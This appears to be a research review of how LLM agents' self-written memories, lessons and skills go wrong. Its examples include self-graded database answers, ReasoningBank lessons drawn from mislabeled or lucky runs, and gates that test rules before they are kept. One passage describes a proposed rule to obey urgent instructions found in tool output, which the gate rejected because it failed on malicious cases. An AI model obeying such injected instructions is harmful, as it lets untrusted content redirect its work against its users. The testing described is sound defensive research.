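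The close match between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence for the loop than it appears. The precision formula gives the share of passes that are wrong for any error rate, whatever caused the errors. The same agent without memory was wrong on 47.6% of the BIRD questions. For that error rate and the same *a* and *r*, the formula gives 43% of passes wrong, even though this agent has no memory to cause further errors. Asadolahi and colleagues give 28% as the prediction without a loop, but that figure assumes the 32% error rate the agent had when its retrieved memories happened to be clean.

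Those questions may also have been easier. The system retrieves memories of similar questions, so if the agent answered those correctly, it may be good at that kind of question. The researchers found a similar slope within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, so difficulty level alone doesn't explain it. But a confusing database could still cause errors in both the old answers and the new one, even if the old answers didn't influence the new one.

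An earlier experiment, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), gives more direct evidence that bad memories cause errors. Adding errors to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, made its performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks. The paper also found that agents follow retrieved examples closely. These results are good reason to think *κ* is above zero, but the BIRD data may overestimate it.

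### Demoting suspect memories

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested a remedy, LUCID, on BIRD. LUCID looks for signs that a stored answer is wrong and, if it finds them, changes the answer's score from 1 to 0. It doesn't retry the question or delete the memory, so the planner can still read the old query, but the query is no longer marked as a success.

LUCID uses three signals, none of which requires knowing the correct answer. The first is a query that fails to run, takes too long or gives different results when run twice. The second is an empty result for a question that should have an answer. The third is a name in the query that doesn't appear in the question. If the question is about schools in Fresno but the query filters for Alameda, the agent may have copied the name from an old memory.

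About 90% of the memories that LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories. This precision is well above the *break-even precision*, which is 50% if demoting a good memory does as much harm as demoting a bad one does good. The signals miss most wrong answers, since a query can run normally and return a plausible but incorrect result. Assuming the three collections measured were each as large as the benchmark, LUCID caught a little over a quarter of the wrong memories.

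The main comparison tested three versions of the agent with the same model, questions and retrieval method. The questions came in a different order in each of the two runs.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own grades | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| The same memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory still helped, even though more than two in five of the trusted memories were wrong. If the fitted line in the BIRD estimates reflects cause and effect, memory is better than no memory as long as less than about 41% of the retrieved memories are trusted but wrong. The actual share was about 34%, which may explain the benefit. A memory with many errors can therefore help on average and still cause failures that a cleaner memory would avoid.

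LUCID's average gain over ordinary memory was 2.9 points, or about 44 questions. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain were 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first run and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second. Each interval describes a single run, so it doesn't show how much the gain would vary across runs. LUCID's own scores differed by 2.4 points between the two runs, nearly as much as the average gain.

The experiment also doesn't show why the scores improved. None of the three agents demoted the same number of memories at random, so some of the gain may have come from the planner relying less on memory in general. The agents also didn't use the signals to fix the query immediately, which might have been a better use of them, since a developer with a reliable sign that a query is broken would normally want to retry before storing anything.

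Other kinds of work would need different signals. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest checking whether code compiles, whether a research agent's citations support its claims, or whether the units in a calculation are consistent. They tested the complete method only on database queries.

### Results from other memory systems

No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites it as earlier work on misleading memories but tests a different part of the process. Other studies are relevant to the original study's main claims.

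Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, show why two runs are weak evidence. They repeated tests of two memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times on each of three web benchmarks. Results varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. In one group of 48 WebArena tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.1 points without memory and 10.4 with ReasoningBank. A chance event early on can change what an agent stores, which then changes how it handles later tasks.

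They also gave both methods the true outcome of every attempt, so wrong verdicts could not explain the results. ReasoningBank raised the WebArena success rate by 1.5 points with the tasks in their usual order, a gain that could easily have been chance, but did 4.5 points worse than the agent without memory when the tasks were shuffled. The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard, so the agent had been building its memory on tasks it could mostly solve.

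Some of the stored advice was useless even though the verdict behind it was right, so a better checker alone would not have solved the problem. The model that wrote the memories lacked the information that the agent could use only a browser, and it kept recommending APIs the agent couldn't use. Adding clearer information about the environment and more detailed feedback recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

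Another study suggests that an average such as 45% may not describe any real memory. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer from a store of records, add their own answers to it and never delete anything. In 220 runs that started with 90% false records, the stores usually ended up either mostly clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6% of the runs ended with between about 31% and 51% false records, compared with the 20.6% expected if the results were spread evenly.

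A model becomes more likely to copy a false answer as more of the retrieved records repeat it. Once false records are common, the agent adds more of them, but when they are few, they tend to become diluted. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the false answer 71% of the time for facts they barely knew and 41% of the time for facts they knew best. Even a capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

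Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that admits a new record only if it agrees with what is already in the store. This made matters worse, because most of the stored records were false and the filter kept out corrections. Their tests repeated the same questions, whereas each BIRD question is new, so the two results don't conflict directly. But the 42% on BIRD is an average, and the memory could be mostly right for some databases and mostly wrong for others.

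*MemGuard* (2026) gives some further support for revising a memory's score after storing it. Its system keeps a checker's score and confidence with each memory, along with a record of how the agent has used it, and all three affect which memories the agent retrieves, merges or archives. The system beat ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 points on WebArena and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and software tasks. Checking memories only once, when the agent stored them, helped less.

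### Self-judgement in seven games

*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that judges its work more accurately also improves more, using seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. Each model explored an easier version of a game, proposing moves and estimating the reward for each. The game recorded the true reward but didn't show it to the model. After every three exploration games, the researchers tested the model on a harder version.

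The table compares seven models' estimates with the true rewards over 116,117 moves. The models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Game | Agreed on whether the move earned a reward | Expected a reward but got none | Expected none but got one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
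| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

The models' judgements were least accurate in Chess, where the task here is to work out the positions of many pieces, and in Trust Evolution, where the reward depends on an opponent's hidden strategy. The high agreement in other games is less impressive than it looks, because most moves earned nothing and were easy to classify. The third column gives a share of all moves, not just the unrewarded ones, so it understates *a*.

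More accurate judgement did not lead to more improvement. A model's agreement with the game during one stretch of exploration had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in its score at the next test. But each test consisted of only three games, so the scores were too noisy to show a modest relationship. The models also judged each move before seeing its result, so the finding may not apply to an agent that reviews a finished attempt.

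Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own exploration, keeping the moves it had scored highly and removing or correcting the others. In Trust Evolution, the model's score rose from 0 to as high as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, it fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and stayed there. In Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris, it remained at zero. The researchers suggest unreliable self-judgement and differences between the easy and hard versions of Plants vs. Zombies as possible causes of the fall.

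The researchers also compared giving a model its full history of moves and estimated rewards with giving it a short summary of what to repeat and what to avoid. The summary produced the larger gain over the starting score in 25 of 49 combinations of model and game, the full history produced the larger gain in 21, and three were ties.

Summaries worked best when a short rule covered most situations. In Tetris, o3-mini wrote that it should consider the next block, try different rotations and keep the surface low, and it improved more with this advice than with its full history. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 wrote sensible advice about building early defences and covering threatened lanes, but left out the timing and positions that decided each game. It improved much more with its full history than with this advice.

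## How wrong verdicts and lucky successes become rules and skills

A short piece of advice, like o3-mini's for Tetris, can help a model in situations it has never seen, but a bad lesson can also mislead it on tasks that have little in common with the attempt that produced the lesson. A lesson can go wrong in more ways than a stored answer, because the model has to explain an outcome before it can generalise from it, and that explanation may be wrong.

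### One episode in ReasoningBank

Ouyang and colleagues give an example from WebArena's simulated shop, where a customer asks for the date of their first purchase. An agent without memory reads the table of recent orders and gives the date of the latest one. It should have opened the full order history and looked for the earliest order.

Suppose an agent makes this mistake while ReasoningBank is running. If the judge labels the attempt a failure, the system uses a prompt written for failures to have the model work out from the trajectory why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat. The model might write that an agent should open the complete list before answering a question about the earliest item.

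But the reply contains a real date from a real order, so the judge may well accept it. If it does, the same trajectory goes to the prompt for successes, which describes the attempt as successful and has the model think about why. The model will then probably recommend the mistake as a strategy, writing that the recent-orders table is a quick way to find purchase dates.

A false rejection has the opposite effect. If the agent searches the full history and finds the right date but still gets a "failure" label, the model has to find a fault in a sound method. It might produce a warning against paging through long lists. Neither prompt lets the model answer that the label may be wrong.

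The system stores the lesson together with the request and the original trajectory. For each new request, it finds the most similar past request and copies the title and content of that request's lessons into the agent's instructions. The agent has to discuss whether to use each lesson before it acts, but it doesn't see the old trajectory or the verdict. If it follows the bad advice on another question about old orders and the judge accepts that answer too, the system stores a second lesson in favour of the same mistake.

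By default, the agent sees lessons from only one past task, which limits how far each lesson spreads. On the shopping tasks, the success rate fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four.

Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method, learns only from successes. A model turns each successful trajectory into a *workflow*, a description of a type of task followed by two to five steps. For example, the workflow for finding a software project's most active contributor is to open the project's page, then its list of commits, then its list of contributors. The method loses a good example when a success is wrongly rejected, and stores a bad workflow when a failure is wrongly accepted. In the version that Ye and colleagues tested, the agent sees every stored workflow on every task, so a bad one can also affect unrelated tasks.

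### How many lessons start from the wrong label

On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's judge matched the benchmark's verdicts 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues don't give separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections. If both were 27.3% and the agent succeeded on 40% of its tasks, close to the 39.0% it achieved without memory, the judge would pass 291 successes and 164 failures in 1,000 attempts. About 36% of the "success" lessons would then come from failures. The judge would reject 109 successes and 436 failures, so 20% of the "failure" lessons would come from successes.

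The same accuracy could come from a different mix of errors. If the judge's errors were all false acceptances, about 41% of the "success" lessons would come from failures, and the "failure" lessons would all be labeled correctly. If they were all false rejections, 31% of the "failure" lessons would come from successes, and the "success" lessons would all be labeled correctly. Some of the disagreements may also come from errors in the benchmark, since WebArena's original evaluators reject many correct attempts.

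Even with this many wrong labels, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on these tasks from 39.0% to 49.7%. The rate was 46.5% when the system learned from successes alone, so lessons from failures contributed to the gain.

### Testing ReasoningBank with random errors

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the judge's accuracy matters by replacing its labels with the benchmark's and then flipping some of them at random. Flipping one label in ten simulates a judge that is 90% accurate, and flipping half simulates a coin toss. Unaltered labels gave the highest success rate, but the rates were similar for simulated accuracies between 70% and 90%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to noise in the verdicts.

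The test supports this only for random errors. Randomly flipping labels is as likely to mislabel an obvious failure as a convincing one. If a trajectory ends in an error message but is labeled "success", the model writing the lesson may have little to recommend. A real judge is more likely to pass failures that look like successes, and these give the model a plausible but mistaken method to describe.

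Random flips also scatter errors across unrelated tasks, whereas a judge with a particular weakness repeats the same error. If it always accepts an agent's claim to have applied a search filter, the system will store several versions of the same bad lesson under similar requests, and retrieval by similarity will keep finding them. ReasoningBank uses one model as agent, judge and writer, so a misunderstanding can pass through all three steps uncorrected, and the noise test doesn't cover such shared errors.

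The test used only 187 tasks, so it could also have missed a moderate effect of random errors. When Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank six times on the same shopping tasks with a different model, the best and worst runs were 8.0 points apart. They note that studies of web agents usually report a single run.

### Replacing the judge with the benchmark's verdicts

If wrong labels were the main problem with distilled lessons, correct labels should make the lessons reliable. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce tested this indirectly when they replaced the LLM judge, which they considered too noisy, with each benchmark's own verdict. GPT-5-mini was the agent and also wrote the lessons.

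They used WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks also require the agent to interpret images; and SCUBA, which covers work in customer-management software. Each result in the table is an average of three complete runs, each starting with an empty memory. The agent without memory handles each task separately, so the researchers used one baseline for all task orders.

| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
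|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, usual order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena had a *p*-value of 0.23. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments. With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and the *p*-value was 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

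On WebArena, shuffling the tasks left ReasoningBank about 4.5 points behind the agent without memory. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks than in the usual order. Two other models showed the WebArena pattern more weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0% without memory, 51.0% with ReasoningBank in the usual order and 48.0% after one shuffle. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, scored 40.6%, 40.5% and 37.0% in the same three conditions.

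The gain with Gemini is much smaller than the one Ouyang and colleagues reported, from 46.7% to 53.9%, using the same model and labels from an LLM judge. Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong, but the two starting scores were close. The studies used different agent software, and Ye and colleagues included the map tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had left out, so we can't tell what caused the difference. The comparison does show that better verdicts don't guarantee a larger gain.

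It is also unclear why task order matters so much. Lessons from failures may be part of the reason, but they can't be the whole reason. The usual order starts with easier tasks, so after a shuffle, more of the first lessons come from failures, which may be harder to explain than successes. However, Agent Workflow Memory, which doesn't use failures, still lost 4.3 to 5.0 points when the order changed, compared with 5.6 to 6.5 for ReasoningBank.

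A third method did no better. It let a model inspect each finished task and its result, then edit the agent's instructions or write new skills as files. On a benchmark of office software, the average success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### A wrong verdict, a lucky success and a wrong explanation

Ye and colleagues also read some of the stored lessons. The bad ones had various causes, and a more accurate checker would have removed only some of them.

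One rule came from a wrong verdict. Replacing the judge with the benchmark's evaluators removed the judge's errors, but the evaluators made errors too. In a shopping task, a customer asked how much they had spent on 19 April 2023. The agent searched the whole order history, found nothing for that date and correctly answered $0.00. The evaluator required the text "0" and rejected "0.00", so it marked the attempt as a failure. To explain this supposed failure, the model wrote that the agent should look for purchases under other accounts, email addresses or guest checkouts. Following that advice would send the agent on a pointless search whenever the true answer is zero.

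A different lesson came from a correct answer that the agent reached by a poor method. The agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website failed to produce a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, to get about 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, guessed a range of speeds and answered yes.

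The verdict was right, because the drive does take less than an hour. But the agent succeeded partly because the question required only a rough estimate. An estimate of 20 to 40 minutes is enough to answer "within an hour?" but useless if the user wants the exact driving time. The model still stored the method as a "robust" fallback for finding routes. The earlier such a lesson entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved and used it. Over three runs in the usual order, ReasoningBank averaged 48.6% on the map tasks, compared with 53.2% without memory, though Ye and colleagues don't show that this lesson caused the drop.

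The model can also draw the wrong lesson from a correct verdict. One user of the shopping site wrote that they had jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and wanted something that could help. The task was to find a mouth guard in the shop, but the agent gave general health advice without ever opening the shop, so the evaluator rightly failed it. The model's lesson was to ask patients about their symptoms, medications and dental history before giving medical guidance, when the agent should have looked for a product.

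A perfect outcome checker would have prevented only the lesson about missing purchases. A checker would have to examine the method as well as the answer to catch the distance estimate, and the model needed the task's requirements to explain the mouth-guard failure. Extra information that included scoring criteria recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but ReasoningBank still performed worse than the agent without memory.

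### Lessons written from good and bad luck

These cases show that chance can affect a lesson, but not how much. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki measured the effect by holding the decision fixed and assigning the outcome.

The experiment used 256 invented workplace tasks, such as exporting sales records. For each task, the agent could choose between two tools that differed only in reliability. A log showed how often each had worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

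A scripted agent then used one of the tools, and the experiment made the run either succeed or fail with a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from the run using ReasoningBank's prompts, slightly adapted to the new setting. In a new session, the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

A single failure should hardly affect this choice. In one sample log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the worse tool's 60.4%.

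Nakayashiki tested 11 models and fixed the analysis in advance. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson written from that failure. They did so only 0.4% of the time when given either an irrelevant memory item or a lesson written from a success of the same tool. The models saw the same log and failure report in all three conditions, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools.

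Not all of the 11.6% is clearly irrational. In half of the logs, a recent failure could have meant that the tool was currently broken. The other half included a note that failures were independent one-off events, so choosing the worse tool there was plainly a mistake. The lesson's effect was 18.1 points with the first half and 4.2 points with the second.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, and what happened when Nakayashiki changed the prompt for writing lessons. One change told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used a single prompt for successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change.

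| Model | Lesson from ReasoningBank's prompt | Lesson after a note to judge the decision | Lesson from a single prompt | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
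| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

With ReasoningBank's prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after a chance failure. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one of its lessons that about one failure in eight runs was to be expected. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether a model writes better lessons or is better at ignoring bad ones.

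The prompt for failures may cause part of the problem. It is worded as if something went wrong with the attempt, and it tells the model to prevent that next time. The released code also favours concrete "recovery procedures" in this prompt, while the version printed in the paper asks for general insights. Some of the harmful lessons recommended switching to the other tool after an error, which would be sensible within the same run, but the model reading them applied the advice to its first choice in the next run. The single prompt reduced the effect most on average, but it changed two things at once. Nakayashiki also tested it only with meaningless failures, so it might stop a model from learning that a tool really has broken.

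Lucky successes did almost no harm in this experiment. After the worse tool happened to work, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant item. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main exception and chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without it. But every model could see a log showing that the tool was unreliable, and Nakayashiki did not test models without the log. A lucky success could do more damage outside the experiment, because most agents don't keep such a log, and the agent that estimated driving times didn't have one.

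The harmful lessons had an effect only when combined with a reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Simply reminding models of the failure a second time might have had a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

Nakayashiki also gave the models a memory item with an instruction to use the worse tool, but no reason to do so. Kimi K3 never followed the instruction and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both often followed the bad lessons they had written themselves.

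### How a deleted rule can return

A bad rule can return after a developer deletes it, because the agent may already have acted on it many times. Suppose a shopping agent follows a rule to search without filters, and some attempts succeed anyway. The records of those attempts show the agent searching without filters and succeeding, so a model that later extracts lessons from them may write the same rule again.

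Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. The bad rule shapes the evidence from which the model derives later rules, whereas in Asadolahi and colleagues' feedback loop, an agent reads a wrong memory and makes a new mistake.

Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that a model extracting a new rule works from records made under the influence of a bad one. Let *α* be the chance that the new rule is then bad too, and *η* the chance that the system stores it. The chance that one extraction passes through all three steps is

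*q* × *α* × *η*.

If *q* is 50%, *α* is 30% and *η* is 80%, this is 12%. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the old records, so it may not lower *q*. A developer could lower *q* by also removing the affected records, or lower *η* by testing new rules before storing them.

The evidence that this happens in practice is correlational. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier rules and the ones a model wrote later. They marked a rule as bad if it was associated with lower success on later tasks, but the rule may not have caused the failures, because the agent may have retrieved it on harder tasks. Even a high *α* wouldn't prove causation, because a model that tends to write a certain bad rule might also write it from unaffected records.

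### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a system called Anti-Persistence, which stores trajectories and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it either shows the agent similar past trajectories or has a model turn them into temporary guidance. This guidance can describe useful actions, set out a plan or list mistakes to avoid. The system chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. After the task, it deletes the guidance and stores the new trajectory.

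They compared this with three other kinds of memory, using three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science tasks. Each system did ten rounds of training tasks and was then tested on separate ones. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks for each model.

| What the agent keeps | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
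| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Both | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

On average, all four kinds of memory did better than no memory. Adding stored rules to the trajectories lowered Llama's score by about ten points but raised Gemma's slightly, so whether stored rules do harm seems to depend on the model. For Gemma, keeping everything worked nearly as well as discarding the guidance.

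Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use past trajectories, which could account for some of its advantage. A more direct comparison changed only whether the system stored the guidance after using it. On ALFWorld, Llama succeeded 54.7% of the time when the system discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also did better on WebShop, by 12.3 points for Llama and 6.7 for Qwen. These results favour temporary guidance, but they don't show that bad rules led to more bad rules. Llama may have done worse because it retrieved advice written for a different task.

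By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues reported a higher success rate with ReasoningBank's distilled lessons (48.8%) than with Synapse, which stores trajectories (42.1%), on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SCUBA, however, Ye and colleagues found that Synapse scored 33.2%, ahead of ReasoningBank at 31.1% and Agent Workflow Memory at 28.0%. Wang and colleagues' experiment also ran for ten rounds, which gave bad rules more time to spread than a single pass through a benchmark does. No study has yet varied both the number of rounds and the type of memory on the same tasks, so it is unclear when a stored rule is more useful than the trajectory it came from.

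Temporary guidance still depends on correct verdicts. Anti-Persistence sorts its records by outcome, taking examples to follow from the successes and mistakes to avoid mainly from the failures, so a failed run wrongly marked as a pass supplies a bad example. This error is easier to repair than one in a system with stored rules, though. A developer can correct the label on that one record, and the system will use the corrected record the next time it writes guidance. With stored rules, the developer would also have to find every rule a model had derived from the record. In both systems, trajectories from tasks where the agent followed the bad advice would remain.

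## Testing a rule or skill before it is kept

A passing verdict covers one attempt, but an agent will apply a stored rule to tasks that no checker has judged. The lesson about estimating driving times came from a correct answer, and the agent would probably have succeeded again on the same task with the lesson in memory. To find out whether a lesson helps elsewhere, a developer has to try it on other tasks, including some where it might do harm.

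### Where a lesson helps and where it harms

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first studied what happens when an agent stores its lessons without testing them. The agent wrote a lesson after each episode, and the researchers compared its scores with and without that lesson on four groups of cases. The table illustrates the groups with invented tasks, using the paper's rule that an agent asked to reschedule something should edit the existing calendar event.

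| Group | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The original task and small variations | Move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday |
| Near transfer | Tasks that need the same behaviour in another context | Postpone a dentist's appointment by a week |
| Boundary contrast | Similar-looking tasks where the rule should not apply | Keep the rescheduled meeting and add a second one |
| Archived success | Tasks the agent had already solved | Set a reminder for an event |

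Many lessons improved performance on near-transfer tasks but hurt it on boundary tasks. Broad lessons with few conditions did much more damage than specific ones, on boundary tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it selected them only by whether they improved the source episode. When the researchers added a condition to some of the harmful lessons, those lessons did less harm and kept much of their benefit.

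### The falsification gate

Tang and colleagues then built a gate called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). A model turns each lesson into a hypothesis that specifies when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and which program will check it. The system adds the hypothesis temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases.

Eight cases test whether the rule helps where it should. Another 16 are chosen to expose its mistakes, such as tasks just outside its conditions, and 16 more come from the archive of solved tasks. By default, the system keeps the rule if it raises the average score on the first eight cases by at least three points, fails on no more than 5% of the cases chosen to expose mistakes, and lowers the average score on the archived tasks by no more than one point. If the rule helps but is too broad, the system can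 narrow the rule's conditions once and test it again.

The system kept the calendar rule only after it was revised and retested. The rule originally applied to any request that mentioned "reschedule", so it also affected requests to cancel an event or change only a reminder. That version raised the score on the first set by 10.4 points but failed 3 of the 16 cases in the second. The narrower version applies only if exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. It raised the score by 7.6 points and failed no cases in the second set.

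The system rejected another rule that told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The rule helped on several target tasks, but it failed 5 of 16 cases, which included malicious instructions. No simple condition separated the good uses from the bad ones. In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 proposed rules. Another 101 cleared the threshold for gain but failed the other tests.

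With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, the complete FGSE system scored 39.8% on WebArena and 78.8% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. ACE, which continually revises a collection of advice without this gate, scored 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. On separate tasks, 3.6% of FGSE's stored updates did harm, compared with 7.9% of ACE's. The two systems differ in other ways, so removing one part of FGSE at a time gives better evidence of what each part contributes. Without the cases designed to expose mistakes, the WebArena score fell to 37.4% and the share of harmful updates rose to 10.6%. Without narrowing, the score was 37.1% and the harmful share was 4.4%.

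The 3.6% average is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by benchmark, which shows higher rates on 10 of 14 benchmarks and a maximum of 13.1%. The test sets are also small. One failure in 16 is more than 5%, so a rule must pass all 16 cases. Even then, its true failure rate could be as high as about 17%. The paper proves a stronger guarantee for a gate that uses confidence limits and fresh cases, but the default gate compares raw rates with the thresholds.

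Other systems test proposed changes by replaying tasks. In *EVISKILL* (2026), 20.7% to 42.5% of proposed skill edits failed their first replay, depending on the benchmark, although each edit came from real trajectories. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that replays past cases where the agent used the affected skill and accepts the new version only if performance holds or improves.

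### Programs and written advice

A skill stored as code is easier to test because a computer can run it. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a GPT-4 agent that plays Minecraft and keeps a growing library of programs. For a task such as making a stone shovel, the agent writes a program, runs it and uses any errors to revise it. A second GPT-4 instance receives the task and the state of the game and decides whether the agent has finished. If so, the program enters the library. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

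Voyager's skill library helped it in a new Minecraft world. With the library, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three trials, taking 19 rounds on average. Without it, Voyager succeeded in two of three trials and took 36 rounds on average. But the check a program must pass to enter the library shows only that the program worked once, according to the same model that wrote it.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, added a second run for web agents. When an LLM judge passes an attempt, their system, ASI, writes programs for parts of it, such as searching for a product. It then rewrites the recorded actions to call those programs and deletes any actions after the last call, because replaying the original final answer could produce a pass even if the new program did nothing useful. The agent runs the rewritten actions and finishes the task itself.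 ASI stores a program only if the agent used it, every call changed the page and the judge passed the result.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI succeeded on 40.4% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.3% for Agent Workflow Memory and 32.7% for the agent without learning. It added skills after 15.6% of the attempts, about half as often as Agent Workflow Memory. In another test, replacing untested text with tested programs that the agent could read but not run raised success by 4.2 points. Converting those programs back into text raised it further, so some of the benefit seems to come from the testing rather than from the code.

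ASI's second run uses the original task, so it doesn't show that a program helps with other tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) similarly notes that generated tests may show only that a function doesn't crash immediately.

A developer can test written advice only by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without it. Unlike a function, advice such as "Check the full order history" can't be run on its own. An agent has to read it and act on it, and may ignore it or interpret it differently each time. Code needs this comparison too, because an agent may use a working program on the wrong task.

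### Expert-written and model-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts. For each of 18 combinations of model and agent software, the study selected three runs of every task with the skills and three without. Fixed programs scored the results.

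Skills curated by human contributors raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. But the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. The researchers did find plausible causes in some trajectories, such as a skill that replaced a simpler method with a heavy procedure.

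For three of the combinations, they also had the model write its own skills, then gave only those skills to a fresh session of the same model.

| Agent and model | No skills | Model-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice was only one reason for the lower scores. In many of the runs the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills. In others, writing the skills used up effort that the agent needed for the task. In the clearest success, the model had listed the exact components to fix and the page elements that the checker would inspect, so what it wrote wasn't a reusable skill.

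The models wrote these skills without first solving the task, so the results don't measure how well rules learned from experience work. The results also depend on the setup. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of SkillsBench, models scored only 1.3 points lower with model-written skills than with no skills, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that changes to the tasks make scores from different versions hard to compare.

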